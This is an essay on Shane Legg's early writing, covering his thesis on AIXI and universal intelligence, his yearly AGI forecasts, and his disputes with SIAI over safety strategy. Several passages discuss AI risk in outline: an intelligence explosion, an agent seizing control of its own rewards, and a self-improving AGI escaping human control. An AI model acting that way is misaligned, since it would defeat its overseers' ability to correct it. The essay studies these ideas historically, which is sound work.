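# Shane Legg's early writing on machine superintelligence and its risks, 2008–2011

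## The 2008 thesis and its case for taking superintelligence seriously

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. Between 2008 and 2011, in his doctoral thesis, in talks and on his blog, vetta.org, he argued that machines far more intelligent than any human (superintelligence) were possible, might arrive within a few decades and required preparation well in advance. Few researchers would then take this position in public. The thesis, which came first, is 190 pages long. Most of it is mathematics about an idealised agent that nobody could build, and Legg makes the case for preparing in the fourteen-page closing chapter.

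Legg's interest in that mathematics goes back to his studies in New Zealand. According to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, he studied at Waikato University and then wrote a master's thesis at the University of Auckland, under Cristian Calude, on Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction behind his later work. He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, and returned to academia in 2003, according to a speaker's biography in the event notice *machine super intelligence 31st october* (2009). He took his doctorate under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and defended it on 17 June 2008, according to USI Faculty of Informatics' *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). He later joined the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London.

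Superintelligence was an odd subject for a doctorate in 2008, and Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), called the idea "almost taboo" among researchers. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years. The failures that followed embarrassed the field, which lost much of its funding, and by the late 1980s researchers frowned on talk of human-level machines. By 2008 there were small conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can). Legg placed them at the fringe, and reported that most researchers doubted they would live to see truly intelligent machines.

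Much of the discussion of AI risk took place outside universities, at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the term "Friendly AI" for AI designed to keep its goals safe for humanity. SIAI awarded Legg a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars when he finished his doctorate.

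### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The mathematics starts with the problem of predicting the next number in the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also fits these four numbers and gives 33 next. Legg applies two old principles to this problem. The first, which he credits to Epicurus, is to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. The second, Occam's razor, is to treat simpler hypotheses as more likely. Bayes' rule gives a way to update beliefs as data come in, but it does not specify how to choose the starting probabilities.

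Ray Solomonoff answered that question in the 1960s. If you write a computer program by flipping coins, any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its chances. Solomonoff took the starting probability of a sequence to be the chance that such a random program prints it. Regular sequences have short programs, so they start out more probable than messy ones. His method makes predictions by keeping all the programs that reproduce the data so far and averaging their continuations, with each program weighted by its probability of 2^(−ℓ).

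In theory, the method predicts very well. Solomonoff proved that the expected total of its squared prediction errors over an infinite sequence is at most (ln 2)/2 times K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the process generating the data. For a process that takes 100 bits to describe, that limit is about 35. But no computer can carry out the method, because it would have to find every program that prints the data, including programs that run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever produce anything.

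Hutter combined Solomonoff's theory of prediction with decision theory to devise AIXI, an agent that also acts. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. If it knew the rules of its environment, it could search through all possible futures and choose the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI does not know the rules, so it runs the same search over a weighted mixture of every computable environment consistent with its experience so far. As in Solomonoff's theory, the weights halve with each extra bit of description.

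Legg acknowledges that even this ideal agent can fail. In one example, borrowed from Hutter, the agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to permanent reward, the other to no reward ever, and the agent can't go back. No general agent can reliably choose the right door the first time. In another example, only one of N buttons gives a reward. Describing the right button takes only about log₂ N bits, but finding it takes on the order of N presses. With a million buttons, an agent missing just 20 bits of information can make hundreds of thousands of mistakes. Hutter therefore guarantees only that in any class of environments where some agent eventually learns to behave optimally, a version of AIXI defined for that class does so too. The guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes.

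### A formula for intelligence

If AIXI is the best possible general agent, the theory behind it might also yield a scale on which to place all the others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explained why machines need a scale of their own. An IQ score ranks a person against a population, which means little when some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Mental arithmetic and memory tasks, once hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer. They went through dozens of expert definitions and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the thesis Legg turns this into a formula:

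Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, that is, any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment: a computable rule that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards, with the total reward never exceeding 1.
- V(π,μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
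- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- Σ means adding up over all such environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

The goal is part of the environment, which determines what earns reward. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) applies Occam's razor again by giving simple environments much more weight than complicated ones.

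A toy example with three environments shows how steep that weighting is. It compares a specialist, which performs perfectly in the most complex environment and scores zero in the other two, with a generalist that is mediocre in all three.

| Complexity of environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | about 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 |
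| **Score Υ** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.19** |

The generalist's score is almost 200 times higher. Legg draws the same lesson from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores very low because it can only play chess. Under the same formula, a program that can only learn to continue 0000… and 1111… would outscore Deep Blue, because those two tasks are so simple. Legg concedes that this is counter-intuitive but accepts it. He adds that, by this measure, a field building ever narrower systems had been going backwards. He also wonders whether humans would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since human brains specialise in processing information from human senses.

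Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition that cannot be used directly as a test. Legg suggested approximating the formula by testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments.

### The choice of reference machine

The main objection is to the "fixed reference computer" in the definition of K. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and the theory doesn't specify which language to use. This hardly matters for Solomonoff's predictor, because changing the machine changes both K and the bound on errors by a bounded amount. It matters a great deal for agents, because it can reverse their ranking. Suppose that in the toy example a different machine describes the specialist's environment in 2 bits and the other two in 10 and 11. The specialist now scores 0.25 and the generalist about 0.13, so the specialist overtakes the generalist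 even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of any computable policy, even doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. The chosen machine gives a very short description to one particular environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after its first departure. This environment then dominates the sum. They also proved that for a given AIXI agent there is a machine on which it scores almost zero while other agents score almost 1. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had invented AIXI and supervised the thesis.

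Legg anticipated part of this in the thesis. He noted that relative scores can shift with the choice of reference machine, but argued that among simple machines the effect on capable, adaptable agents should be minor. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan had also suggested to him that the agent could keep its memory from one test environment to the next, so that it can adapt to the machine's quirks. Defenders can add that the machines in the 2015 proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural.

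But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine. Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. Requiring a short translation program to some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. Rigged machines can also have short translation programs. One such machine holds AIXI to a fixed policy whenever the policy's expected reward exceeds one in a thousand, and it needs only 10 extra bits to simulate the original machine.

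Extra exploration is a better repair, but it addresses a different fault. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, notes that methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while on one randomly drawn hypothesis, ease AIXI's failure to converge on optimal behaviour. These methods don't fix the score, which still requires somebody to choose a machine.

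So the formula's ranking depends on a choice and is not an objective scale. The thesis closes with a case for preparing for superintelligence that does not need one. It requires only that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals, that it comes in degrees, and that nothing limits it to the human level.

### What general predictors cannot be

AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and in chapter 5 Legg proves that no short, elegant program can come close to it at prediction. Given any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor is wrong at every step of the resulting sequence, yet the sequence's description is barely longer than the predictor's own. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of about n bits or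 more.

Such predictors do exist, but a second theorem limits what anyone can prove about them. If a formal system of mathematics contained a proof that some particular program can learn all sequences up to complexity n, a short search routine could go through all proofs in order until it found one, then print the program. The routine needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. The program would therefore have a description of roughly log n bits, but the first theorem requires about n. This is a contradiction for large n, so no such proof can exist. The theorem is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Legg estimates that it applies from an n of around 1,000 bits.

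The demand for complexity is no great burden in itself for someone building an AI, since a thousand bits is only 125 characters of text. Legg also shows that the sequences which force predictors to be complex are extremely slow to compute. One simple predictor, though far too slow to be practical, can eventually learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. The theorems rule out a simple universal algorithm with a proof of its generality, but people might still arrive at powerful, messy systems by trial and error. Legg concluded that beyond some point work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

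### The case for preparing early

In Chapter 7, Legg moves from theory to the real world. He claims that nobody can dismiss the possibility of superintelligence and that this is enough reason to act, though he does not claim to show that it will come.

Legg first argues that the human brain is nowhere near a physical limit. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time drew 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. Axons, the brain's wiring, are about a micrometre thick and carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, at most a few hundred times a second. Legg compares them with the wires on a microchip, which he describes as 45 nanometres across, carrying signals at 300 million metres per second and running at 4 billion cycles per second. His figure for signal speed is somewhat high, because it is the speed of light in a vacuum and signals on real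 chips travel more slowly, but even a tenth of that speed would be far faster than an axon. The comparison shows that there is room above the human level, but not that anyone knows how to use it. Legg acknowledges that designing such a machine might be beyond human ability.

He then sketches three routes by which people might manage it.

The first is to scale the theory down. Hutter and others had tried this, with little success. One cut-down version of AIXI learned to play simple games with two options per player, looking eight moves ahead. Legg thought a breakthrough was possible, whether here or in neural networks, Bayesian networks or any of a dozen other techniques, but that its timing was impossible to predict.

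Legg discusses brain simulation at the greatest length. According to Legg, a working simulation requires accurate copies of the brain's basic parts and their connections, but not a full theory of how they produce thought. He also expected the job to be smaller than it looks, because the neocortex, which handles most of what people call thinking, has much the same six-layered structure throughout. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area learned to process them. This suggests that the neocortex repeats one general learning mechanism many times. A group at IBM had already announced a simulation on the scale of a mouse's neocortex, with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, running at a seventh of real speed.

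Artificial evolution is the remaining route. Natural evolution took some 3 billion years to get from single cells to multicellular life, but a programmer could skip that stage by giving the agents virtual bodies. Artificial selection could also target intelligence directly, perhaps using a version of Υ, whereas natural selection rewards only the spreading of genes. Legg still suspected that computing power would be insufficient.

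How much computing power would a brain's worth be? Legg repeats a rough estimate that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published before him. The human cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second:

10¹⁴ synapses × 100 firings per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

The fastest computer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, managed about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a tenth of the estimate for the human brain. That estimate is crude because it counts one signal at one synapse as one arithmetical operation, and nobody had shown that the two were equivalent. Legg reports that molecular neuroscientists tended to think the true figure was much higher, while some theorists thought it was lower. He replies that computing power grows so fast that even a large error would make little difference.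 If the figure were a hundred times too low, a big enough machine would arrive about ten years later. This is a good answer about hardware, but it doesn't address when somebody will find the right program to run. The chapter gives no date for AGI; Legg published his dated forecasts on his blog.

Legg quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better one. Repeated, this process would produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Legg adds that humans dominate the earth through intelligence, not strength or speed, so anything that surpassed them in intelligence would hold enormous power. He also argues that moral and political thinking moves slowly. People debated racial and sexual equality for centuries, and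 in much of the world they have not finished. If they wait until superintelligence looks imminent, they will have no time left to think about it. Legg concludes that even a small probability of so large an event is reason to start thinking about it now.

Early work is worthwhile if p × r × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of the event, L is the size of the possible loss, r is the share of that loss that early work would avert, and c is the cost of the work. Legg argues at length that p is not negligible, and briefly but plausibly that L is immense. He claims only that late work will be too late, which does not show that r is high, or that early work would help at all. People thinking in 2008 about machines whose design they could not foresee might have prepared for the wrong ones, and a head start of twenty years would not help much if moral questions really take centuries.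 The value of r could even be negative, because a thesis that persuades readers superintelligence is feasible may also lead some of them to try to build it.

The argument still holds, because in 2008 c was tiny. Suppose p is 1 per cent, r is one in a thousand, and L is the death of everyone then alive, some 6.7 billion people (an illustration; Legg speaks only of "some kind of a nightmare scenario"). The expected benefit is still 67,000 lives, at the cost of a few dozen researchers' salaries. The argument is strong as a case for creating a small field of study where almost none existed. It would need much more support to justify stopping or redirecting AI research, which Legg did not ask for.

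Good's intelligence explosion is the shakier premise. Even if a machine could improve its own design, it is unclear how fast it would improve, or whether each step would make the next one easier or harder. Chapter 5 of Legg's thesis suggests one reason progress could be slow, though he does not make the connection himself. The limits on proof apply to machine designers as much as to human ones, so a machine trying to build a more general successor could not always prove that it had succeeded, and would have to run experiments, which take time.

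More surprisingly, the chapter doesn't explain why a superintelligent machine would do harm. Legg writes that power amplifies intention, but doesn't say whose intention or how a machine would acquire it. He quotes Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but leaves out the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The thesis comes closest to the problem in chapter 4, where Legg replies to critics of the formula. He remarks that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum for ever, like a person taking the perfect drug. He treats this as a flaw to keep out of the mathematical framework, and assumes that people will set a machine's primary goal.

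Legg points readers interested in safety work to SIAI, which he calls "perhaps the premier organisation" in the area, though his later writing revealed disagreements with it. He lists speakers at its 2007 conference, including Rodney Brooks of MIT and Peter Norvig of Google, as a sign that the subject was gaining respect. Their participation is fair evidence that they were interested, but only weak evidence that they agreed. He credits Yudkowsky with a number of documents on safety, ethics and how to develop Friendly AI, and notes that none had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. SIAI listed a paper by Hutter on AIXI among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was investigating whether the theory could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines.

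## The yearly AGI forecasts on vetta.org

Legg published the dates missing from his thesis on his blog, where he reviewed his predictions at the end of each year. In the December post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" for 2025. He added that when it arrived, sceptics would deny it. The full post and its comments are archived on gwern.net.

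That year he tried to be more precise. The year he thought most likely was still about 2025, but his expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible dates, was 2028. He gave a 90% chance that the true date fell between 2018 and 2036. Legg said he had not become more pessimistic. Quantifying his beliefs had shown him that he gave some probability to the 2030s, which raised the average.

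The next two reviews kept the mode and the average. In "Goodbye 2010" Legg dated the prediction back to 1999 and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. In "Goodbye 2011, hello 2012", posted on 31 December 2011, he left it unchanged, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". Other sites quote the forecast paragraphs of both posts. The online essay *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* quotes a prediction Legg added in 2011 of an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learnt, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

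Legg kept his predicted date for human-level AI at 2025, which was 26 years away in 1999 and 14 years away at the end of 2011. His date did not keep receding, as it does in the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. He had already held it for a decade when he wrote the 2009 post, so the arguments there are his reasons for keeping the date and can't be how he arrived at it.

### Computing power

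Legg started with hardware. He had plotted the speeds of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test of how fast a computer solves linear equations. People had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that exponential growth could not last another decade. He predicted that it would continue, reaching about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020, and he expected supercomputers to head for 10²⁰ before 2030 even if progress slowed. IBM's plans also supported his prediction. The company was due to deliver a machine of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS in little more than a year, and was already discussing how to build one fifty times faster from the same technology.

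By the thesis's estimate of the brain's computing power, the predicted machines would match 100 brains and then 10,000. That estimate could be far too low if the brain used quantum effects. Legg asked a quantum physicist at University College London about recent claims of evidence that it does, and the physicist said the claims rested on assumptions that almost everyone in the field thought were false.

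Cheap hardware was improving too. A PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10¹³ FLOPS of matrix multiplication, and Legg had read a paper in which weaker versions of these cards sped up the training of large neural networks about a hundredfold. One commenter objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so people must be building computers the wrong way. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. If you cut the speed to a tenth, each core uses a hundredth of the energy, so 100 slow cores use no more than one fast core and do ten times the work. This helps only with problems that split into many small parallel pieces. Graphics chips were already moving toward this design, and the brain, with its slow neurons, is an extreme case of it.

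Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would still help, because researchers could try more ideas and tolerate less efficient ones. But the forecast now depended mostly on when researchers would find those algorithms, which is the hardest part to predict because there is no growth trend to extrapolate.

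In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the blogger Al Fin (2009) attacked this part of the forecast, arguing that human intelligence "is not algorithmic" because the cortex is complex and often chaotic. Al Fin concluded that computer scientists would be working without a template, which usually takes longer. Chaos alone doesn't show that intelligence isn't algorithmic, since programs routinely simulate chaotic systems such as the weather. The lack of a template is a more serious objection, but Legg thought neuroscience was starting to supply one.

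### The brain as a design

After spending much of 2009 learning neuroscience, Legg concluded that the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He thought it was based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. The brain seemed to use a form called temporal difference learning, in which the learner continually predicts future reward. When the next moment looks better or worse than predicted, the learner uses the difference to correct its earlier prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. Engineers had several versions of the method, and experiments gave some support to at least three of them. Leading researchers told Legg that they already had a good idea of how the brain's version worked and would understand it within ten years.

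In the comments, Legg wrote that many people had told him reinforcement learning was irrelevant to AGI. But if the brain relies on it, a designer has good reason to include it. He argued that as such hints accumulate, the space that must contain a working design "contracts exponentially". If every hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten independent hints leave about one in a thousand. But nobody knew how many designs there were to begin with, or how many more hints it would take, so the argument makes success more likely but can't be used to predict when it will come.

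Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack", and doubted that the neuroscientists studying it would be of much use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would find a substitute first, and that within ten years deep belief networks and similar techniques would yield models powerful enough "to essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". A deep belief network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each layer learns to model the patterns in the layer below, so the higher layers represent more abstract features. Legg wanted models of this kind that could also handle events unfolding in time. The date of 2025 depends heavily on this guess, since it allows about five years to combine the substitute cortex with a reinforcement learner and get the result to work.

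He gave much the same picture in a London talk on 31 October 2009. According to the organiser's blog post, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach 10¹⁵ FLOPS, and researchers would have powerful algorithms like deep belief networks and a fairly good understanding of the brain's reinforcement learning. Many groups would then work on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on 10¹⁸-FLOPS supercomputers. Legg's purpose was to warn about safety, but he also showed how far learning programs had come. MC-AIXI, a scaled-down relative of AIXI, had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple Pac-Man with no built-in strategy for any of them.

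This plan borrows ideas from the brain without copying it. Legg had become less enthusiastic about brain simulation since his thesis. In January 2010, in the comments under his next post, he guessed that hardware able to simulate a brain-sized system would exist in 15 to 25 years. He expected scanners by then to show the brain's overall wiring but not the strengths of its synapses, without which the simulation wouldn't work.

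The post itself, Legg (2010), *The Teenies*, set out what he expected from the coming decade:

- Computers would become about 50 times faster, although he was "a bit nervous" about this and foresaw major trouble with silicon chips late in the decade.
- Machine learning would grow in importance, mostly out of public view.
- More groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and these would become more mainstream and better funded. Some would build small AGIs that learned to do interesting things but were "nowhere near human level intelligence".
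- Concern about the dangers of AI would become less fringe without going mainstream.
- The graphics card market would collapse, because the cards would outrun what consumers wanted.

Readers objected to the last of these, and on 15 January Legg softened it. He now thought 3D displays could double the demand for graphics power, higher resolution could multiply it by five, and better graphics by ten, which together would absorb a hundredfold improvement and probably sustain the market through the decade.

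Legg expected AGI projects to still be nowhere near human level around 2020, but his most likely date for reaching it was only five years later. His main forecast therefore seems to require rapid progress in those five years.

### What the log-normal curve implies

Legg gave a mode, a mean and a range, but he didn't say when he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50 per cent. His figures are enough to work it out. A log-normal curve suits a waiting time, which can't be less than zero but can drag on for very long. Two numbers fix the curve: the median m, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and a measure of spread, σ. They determine the other two averages:

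mode = m × e^(−σ²)

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

Counting from the end of 2009, the mode is 15 years away and the mean is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode gets rid of m:

e^(3σ²/2) = 18/15 = 1.2, so σ ≈ 0.35

m = 15 × e^(σ²) ≈ 16.9 years

That puts the median near the end of 2026. Counting from the end of 2010 or 2011 gives almost exactly the same date. Taking "2025" and "2028" to mean the middle of those years would move the median to mid-2027.

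The curve also fits the range in the 2009 post. The narrowest span that holds 90 per cent of the probability runs from early 2018 to mid-2037. Legg's span, from the start of 2018 to the end of 2036, holds 89 per cent. So he was probably already using a log-normal curve, or something very close to one, when he wrote the post.

In June 2011 Legg gave a rather different forecast. An interviewer asked him by email for the years by which he saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe, and he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. This forecast has much the same centre as the 2009 curve but a far longer tail, with a 10 per cent chance of dates after 2050 instead of less than 1 per cent. A log-normal curve can roughly fit his answers, but only with a σ of about 0.7, twice the earlier value, which puts the mode around 2022 and the mean around 2032.

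Yet six months later he repeated the old mode and mean. Both forecasts exclude catastrophes, so the risk of one can't explain the gap. Maybe he answered the email quickly and in round numbers. Either way, his beliefs about the late dates were less settled than a range like "2018 to 2036" suggests.

An explicit "50 per cent by 2028" also appears in the June 2011 answers, and Legg has stayed close to it since. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he expected AGI around 2028, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports the same odds for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. In 2009 his mean was 2028, but his curve implied a 57 per cent chance of AGI before that year began, so the common claim that he has held this view since 2009 is slightly simplified.

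### Shulman's objection

In the first comment under the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, asked whether most people of similar ability, with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience, would make predictions that clustered in the same way. If not, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could assign 90 per cent probability to a 19-year window.

Legg replied that very few people he knew followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use in designing AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he granted that there was "quite likely a selection bias here". Shulman responded that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT with strong expertise in both fields, disagreed "very strongly", especially with the 90 per cent. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that Tenenbaum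 came from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with AGI. When Shulman asked how much of it he had read, Legg said not a lot, and that what he had seen seemed shaky and speculative.

Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg may have been right about which field would produce AGI, but a forecaster who is 90 per cent sure that it will arrive within a given window also has to be sure that the people who disagree are mistaken, and Legg was dismissing a discipline he admitted he barely knew. The few people he did count as informed were a poor check on his forecast, because someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to study all three subjects. These are reasons to spread the probability more widely, as Legg's own answers of June 2011 did, but they don't count against 2025 as a best guess.

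### How other forecasters compared

Some contemporaries agreed with Legg. Tim Tyler, another commenter, pointed out that his own estimate from October 2008 matched Legg's to the year. In *How long before superintelligence?*, Tyler drew a curve that peaks around 2025, but the curve is for superintelligence, which he expected soon after human-level AI. The agreement is weak support for Legg's forecast because both men extrapolated computing power in similar ways and then had to guess how long the software would take.

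A 2009 survey by Seth Baum and colleagues gives a broader comparison. It covered 21 people at the AGI-09 conference, most of them active AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the answers, including the median dates for an AI that can pass for human in conversation (the Turing test). The reading notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* give medians for human-level AI from slightly later surveys of AI researchers.

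| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 (calculated from his curve) | late 2020 | late 2026 | mid-2036 |
| Legg, June 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| AGI-09 attendees (Turing test) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Later surveys of AI researchers | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Legg and the AGI-09 attendees gave similar early dates but disagreed about how long AGI might take if progress was slow. Treated as one person's forecast, the AGI-09 medians imply roughly a 40 per cent chance for the window to which Legg gave 90. The survey probably leaned early. AI Impacts notes that people who attend such a conference are likely to be optimists about timing, and the milestone the organisers seem to have had in mind, an hour of ordinary conversation, may be easier than matching people at everything. Even so, the median came some 13 years after Legg's. The attendees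 shared his view that ideas mattered more than resources. When asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding, they moved their dates by only a few years.

Larger collections of predictions show the same split between AGI researchers and the rest of the field, although a mistake hid it at first. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gathered 95 forecasts and found that the most common ones put AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the second finding to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, forecasts by I. J. Good and Hans Moravec appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

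Armstrong also sorted the data by profession. Among AGI researchers, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8 per cent more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27 and 23 per cent. He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the gap between the two groups is wide.

Legg's forecast, with a mode 15 years away and a mean 18 years away, was typical for an AGI researcher but unusually optimistic for an AI researcher. AGI researchers may have known something their colleagues had missed, or people who already thought AGI was close may have been more likely to work on it. The data fit both explanations equally well. Legg had certainly chosen to work on AGI, and in January 2010 he mentioned under *The Teenies* that he and a few colleagues were looking for someone to fund their own AGI project.

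## Legg's views on AI risk and safety as DeepMind was founded

In August 2009, five months before he mentioned looking for a backer, Legg criticised SIAI's strategy in a post called "Funding safe AGI". He had the impression that SIAI considered AGI extremely dangerous and believed that only one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct design could produce anything safe. Legg called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail.

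He suggested that SIAI should instead act as a kind of venture capital company for AGI, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and picking up new teams with new ideas. It would also develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, SIAI would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

SIAI had briefly done something similar, helping to provide seed money in 2008 for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. OpenCog's founder, Goertzel (2010), recalled in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the relationship faded after SIAI's leadership changed and SIAI decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus.

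### Can safety wait for a working design?

An example with invented numbers illustrates why Legg disliked betting on a single project. Suppose SIAI has a 1 per cent chance of building AGI first and its design would be perfectly safe, while anyone else's AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe. SIAI's project then adds 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of a safe outcome. Work that raised everyone else's chance from 10 to 12 per cent would add about 2 points.

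SIAI's best reply is that late work can't produce even that small improvement, because nobody can add safety to a design that wasn't built for it. Its staff made this case in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), after SIAI had been renamed MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, offered what he called an imperfect analogy with autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how a system will behave choose a very different architecture from those who just want to solve a problem with little design effort. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge", a patchwork that works but wasn't designed to give guarantees. If he was right, Legg's parent organisation would tend to pick the wrong teams, because it would reward quick progress. By the time it turned to safety, the leading team might have to start again while its rivals carried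 on.

Experience with large AI models gives this reply some support. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that Gemini, Google's AI model, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly disturb other constraints, so engineers can't simply add safety at the end. But Shah's team learned this by working on a real system, as Legg thought people would have to.

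Goertzel attacked SIAI's position more directly. He wrote after SIAI sympathisers had filled the comments on his blog with warnings that his project could kill everyone. He could find no clear published argument for their view, so he reconstructed one from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
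- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, leaving people little hope of stopping it.
- Unless somebody has designed the AGI to be provably friendly, this rapid improvement will very probably produce a machine that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the first claim plausible but doubted the others. He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof, because it would depend on current physics, which might change, and on a precise mathematical definition of "friendliness", which nobody had. He preferred to build early systems such as "artificial toddlers", study their ethics as well as their thinking, and then decide whether to continue, pause or build something to guard against dangerous AI.

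Both Goertzel's plan and Legg's require a period in which a system is advanced enough for people to learn something about safety from it but not yet able to escape their control. Their approach is better than trying to prove things about machines nobody has designed if that period lasts for years, but if it lasts for weeks, SIAI is right that the safety work has to come first. Goertzel expected gradual progress toward human-level AGI but admitted he couldn't estimate the odds of a sudden takeoff after that.

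### The Halloween Scenario

Legg gave his London talk two months after the post. The announcement, *ExtroBritannia*, listed his topics, the last of which was whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. Wood reports that about 50 people attended the talk at Birkbeck College, and that the last of Legg's 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

The scenario was the forecast described above, in which many groups work on brain-like AGI and the most promising groups move from petaflop desktops (10¹⁵ FLOPS) to exaflop supercomputers (10¹⁸ FLOPS). To support his view that researchers would soon understand the brain's reinforcement learning system, Legg cited recent work on genetically modified mice, in which experimenters could switch parts of the system on and off to learn what each part did.

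The problem, Legg wrote, was that by then "there will be no practical theory of Friendly AI". He said that even the people working on one did not expect significant progress in time.

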